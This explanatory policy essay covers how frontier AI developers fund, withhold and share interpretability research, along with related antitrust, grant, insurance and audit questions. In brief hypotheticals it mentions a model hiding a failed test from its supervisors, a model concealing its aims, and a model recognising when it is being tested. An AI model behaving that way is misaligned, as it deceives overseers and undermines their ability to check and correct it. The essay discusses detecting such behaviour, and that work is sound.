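In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Extracts from the Financial Times article in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing its transformer papers now. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

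Researchers also told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Holding back the first kind of work would protect Google's image. The second is harder to explain as an attempt to look better than a competitor, though Google may have wanted to avoid a public dispute.

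None of these examples is about interpretability, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept publishing. It published its disappointing results with autoencoders shortly before the report and released Gemma Scope 2 eight months after it. However, a rule against publishing unflattering results would affect a study of Gemini's hidden faults more than tools for the open Gemma models, and Google's public suites cover only Gemma. This could reflect caution about Gemini, though outsiders would have little use for autoencoders for a private model anyway.

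If a developer embargoed a test for deception for six months, a competitor could release its next model before learning about the test, since developers are only a few months apart. The same delay would matter much less for research that takes years to become useful. An embargo could also increase competitors' spending, because a company that needed the test immediately would have to develop its own.

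The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that over the previous year Google had reassigned most of the scientists who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The newspaper described this as part of an overhaul of Google's research strategy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Reassigning scientists is a different decision from restricting what they publish, but it suggests that the company's priorities have continued to change.

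### When interpretability makes models more capable

Developers may also have a safety reason to withhold interpretability research. Someone who understands how a model works may be able to build a more powerful one, which could bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Some supporters of interpretability therefore think researchers should stop publishing any findings that could significantly advance capabilities.

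These supporters doubt that the field is close to such findings, and they accept that secrecy would slow its growth. But they expect that research deep enough to make advanced AI safe would produce serious capability gains before it solved the safety problem, so researchers would need to stop publishing before those gains arrived. For now, they think it matters far more to stop publishing research aimed directly at making models more capable.

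Some safety research has turned out to have other uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make models follow human wishes. It also made chatbots good enough to sell, and the revenue paid for more capability research. Researchers still disagree about whether its overall effect was good. Alibaba's use of sparse autoencoders to improve its Qwen models is a much smaller example from interpretability.

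The case for publishing a paper depends on whether its safety benefit outweighs the risk from faster AI progress. Suppose a paper would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points by helping developers find faults in their models, while each month of faster progress would raise it by 0.2 points. The paper would be worth publishing if it sped up progress by one month (adding 0.2 points), but not by three (adding 0.6). Nobody can measure either effect in advance, and researchers who hope to publish may overestimate the benefit and underestimate the risk.

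Secrecy also does less to delay more capable AI when the researchers work for a company that is trying to build the most capable AI. Anthropic wants capability advances when they improve its understanding of safety or its competitive position, so it could still use a finding it kept private in the next Claude. Suppose a finding lets any developer reach its next level of capability two months sooner. If Anthropic is ahead and uses the finding, the most capable model arrives two months sooner whether or not Anthropic publishes. If Anthropic is a month behind the leader, that model arrives two months sooner if Anthropic publishes, but only one month sooner if Anthropic uses the finding privately.

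Keeping an interpretability finding private would increase Anthropic's lead over rival developers, or help it take the lead. Anthropic could use the extra time for safety work, or it could keep racing to build more capable models. A developer that cites safety as its reason for withholding a finding should therefore be willing to let an outside evaluator check whether it has used the finding to train its own models.

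## Sharing the cost of interpretability research as well as the results

A developer that stops publishing to protect itself from free-riders also loses the outside corrections and recruits that publication brings. It could keep publishing at a lower cost if others paid for part of the research. Several arrangements might achieve this, and a company could take advantage of each in a different way.

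| Arrangement | Who pays for research | What binds them | How a free-rider could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research fund | Member developers | A contract | Stay out and read the results |
| Public or charitable grants | Taxpayers or donors | The terms of the grant | Cut its own budget when the grants arrive |
| Shared insurer | Developers, through premiums | The policy, or a law requiring one | Buy as little cover as possible |
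| Required examination of its own models | Each developer | The law | Do the least an auditor will accept |
| Shared incident reports | Nobody, since reports fund no research | Usually a voluntary agreement | Report very little |

### A joint research fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, comes closest to running a joint fund. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research on reducing the risks of frontier models, though Felstead mentions no interpretability project. In March 2025 the Forum also announced a voluntary agreement that lets members share information with one another, but Felstead found very few public details about how it works.

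Sharing information is cheap compared with funding research. If OpenAI tells Google DeepMind that one of its models hid a failed test from its supervisors, Google DeepMind can look for the same behaviour in Gemini the next day. But someone still has to pay researchers to find out why the model did it and to build a tool that catches it, and the warning doesn't reduce either company's research costs.

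A voluntary fund is hard to set up, as the earlier example of developers A, B and C shows. In that example, A pays for all 6 units of shared research, although 11 would be best for the group. Suppose a fund bought 11 units and charged each developer in proportion to the value it placed on knowledge, so that A paid 6, B paid 3 and C paid 2. A would get more knowledge for the same money. B would pay 3 for extra knowledge worth only 1.8 to it (3 × ln(11/6)), so it would refuse, and C would refuse for the same reason. If A paid 8.2, B paid 1.7 and C paid 1.1, all three would be slightly better off, but A would be covering about three quarters of the cost.

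B would do better still if A and C went ahead without it. A and C would gain by funding 8 units between them, and B could read the results without paying. B's payoff would be 6.2, compared with 5.5 inside the fund.

The fund could stop this by giving its results only to members. B's alternative would then be to do its own research in private, for a payoff of 0.3, so it would willingly pay 3 to join. But companies outside the fund would lose access to the results, and they might be the ones that most need them. xAI and Alibaba, for example, are not on Felstead's list of the Forum's members. A better compromise might be to publish everything and give members a benefit that a paper can't provide. Each member could send researchers to the joint project, and they would return knowing how to apply its methods.

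### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that fund research together have to consider American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal whatever the motive. Courts judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

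The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the harm they actually caused, instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover many kinds of joint safety research. It does not cover agreements to restrict what members release, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly finds that existing law only partly protects companies that agree to slow down. Developers could therefore fund interpretability research together with much less legal risk than if they agreed to delay their next models.

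Felstead argues for a safe harbour, a rule that declares defined kinds of cooperation lawful, because uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would probably allow. The government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors offered some reassurance until the antitrust agencies withdrew them in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 and had not issued one by July. Even the old guidelines might not have protected a fund that included most frontier developers, because their safe harbour covered only research collaborations that had at least three independent rivals doing comparable work.

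A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would probably respond to a proposed venture. The letter would not stop other companies from suing.

### The 2026 talks and the proposed exemption

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the talks began in July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body under federal oversight. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*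 adds that the three companies were working on an industry standards body.

None of these accounts mentions a shared research budget. Asianet Newsable, summarising a Bloomberg report, describes the talks as cooperation on safety rather than a plan to slow development. A standards body could affect spending indirectly by requiring members to run set tests on their own models, but it would not make anyone pay for developing new interpretability methods.

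Anthropic asked for more legal protection than OpenAI thought necessary. Amodei wrote that the government would have to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

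Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed something much narrower. NDTV Profit reports that their exemption would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. If OpenAI used an interpretability tool and found that a model was hiding its aims, the exemption might let it warn competitors privately. The exemption matters less for sharing the tool, because a company that publishes a paper on its own initiative has made no agreement with anyone. It also would not create a research budget.

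It was unclear in late November whether the proposal would become law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had got it into the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But the Senate had not begun to debate its version of the bill after a procedural vote failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported that lawmakers still hoped to pass a final bill by the end of 2026.

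The exemption that Banks and Schiff want already exists for cybersecurity. A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and the House version of the defence bill would extend this exemption to 2035. The 2015 law was not meant to make companies share the cost of security research, and it has not done so.

Opponents mostly object to giving the largest companies a legal privilege. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, since both could keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that a few companies with aligned commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that a coordinated slowdown would let unprofitable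 developers cut their spending without fear that a rival would overtake them.

The cartel argument is strongest against a slowdown and weaker against a joint interpretability fund that publishes its results, because Cohere could use them too. But members could use a fund as an excuse to close their own teams, and collaboration can reduce the amount of research done when little of it would have leaked to competitors anyway. Antitrust officials would have good reason to ask whether a fund added to its members' own programmes or replaced them.

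Few antitrust specialists support an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes former senior officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who consider existing law sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said in September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His department was considering whether to extend its 2014 guidance on sharing cyber-threat information to AI. In November, most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

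OpenAI's position therefore looks reasonable for the talks as Lehane described them. A joint interpretability project would probably not need an exemption either, so the lack of an exemption does not explain why the developers have not announced such a project. Free-riding is a better explanation, because each developer would prefer the others to pay.

### Public and philanthropic money

Governments and charities can fund research whose results everyone may use, and they don't need the consent of the companies that benefit. But their money may replace money that companies would have spent anyway. In the three-developer example, if a charity paid for 4 units of open research, A would cut its own spending from 6 units to 2, and the total would stay at 6.

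This effect is smaller if developers also gain something from doing the research themselves. With the modest private return from the earlier table (r = 1), the three developers together spend about 7.6 units without a grant. With a grant of 4 units, their own spending falls to about 5.5 and total spending, including the grant, rises to about 9.5. Slightly more than half of the grant therefore replaces private spending.

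A funder can do much better by matching what developers spend than by giving an ordinary grant. Suppose developers get no private return from the research and a government pays 45% of the cost of any research they publish. A unit now costs A only 0.55, so A continues until the total is about 11 units, the best level for the group. A still pays about 6, and the government pays about 5. If the government had given those 5 units as an ordinary grant, the total would have remained at 6. However, the matching scheme does not make B or C pay anything, and it gives every developer a reason to relabel ordinary product work as interpretability, so someone would have to check the claims.

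A levy would make B and C contribute. If a government charged A 6, B 3 and C 2 and spent the money on open research, the total would be 11 and A would pay no more than it does now. The government would have to guess how much each developer values the research, perhaps from the developer's revenue or computing power. A developer in another country could still read the results without paying.

Grants are less likely to replace private spending if they pay for things companies would not fund themselves. For example, developers have little reason to fund a university's attempt to disprove the developers' results, or to train doctoral students whom a competitor may hire.

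### Insurers

An insurer that covers several developers would benefit from research that makes all of them safer. The earlier $10 million safety project would spare three developers $8 million each. If those losses were legal claims that an insurer had to pay, an insurer covering only one developer would save $8 million and would also refuse to fund the project. An insurer covering all three would save $24 million, so it would fund the project and recover the cost through premiums.

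*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a broader case for insurance as a remedy for underfunded safety research. Insurers in other industries have funded safety research, audited their customers and enforced private safety codes. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, and some insurers have underpriced risks to win business or accepted paperwork as proof of safety. Trout concludes that a single specialised insurer would be best for frontier AI, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, covering a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies leave out.

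Trout does not expect this to happen unless a law requires developers to buy such cover. The law would also have to stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurance company it owns, since that would leave the risk with the developer. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund his research but would benefit from more demand for insurance.

Policy limits would weaken the insurer's incentive to fund research. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $50 billion. A method that lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 million a year to the insurer and $50 million a year to society as a whole. The insurer would fund interpretability only if it thought this would reduce claims more than better behavioural tests would, and nobody has shown that yet.

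### Rules that make each developer examine its own models

A legal duty to examine one's own models sets a minimum for each developer's work on its own products, whereas the other arrangements are meant to share the cost of new methods. If the law required B to do 3 units of interpretability work on its own models, B would have to do them however much A had published, so A could publish freely without enabling B to do nothing.

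Some lawmakers are moving towards outside checks on AI developers. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a review of policy in Washington, describes an Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that two members of Congress released a draft bill in June that would require audits twice a year and fine companies up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft's safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The original draft would have overridden some state laws for three years. Kasanmascheff reports that a revised outline, published on 19 November, would instead set a federal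 minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

These accounts mention audits and risk plans but no duty to use interpretability. An auditor could accept behavioural tests alone. The developer would then have little reason to look inside its model, unless the auditor also asked whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September does less to prevent free-riding. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which commits a company to spending on research. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could abandon it if the work became expensive.

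An auditor's independence matters because a developer that wants to do the minimum will look for an auditor who accepts it. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That would average $200 million a year, enough to make a firm reluctant to lose the client. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the work. It could also require auditors to publish their methods, so that methods one developer paid for would help auditors examine other developers.
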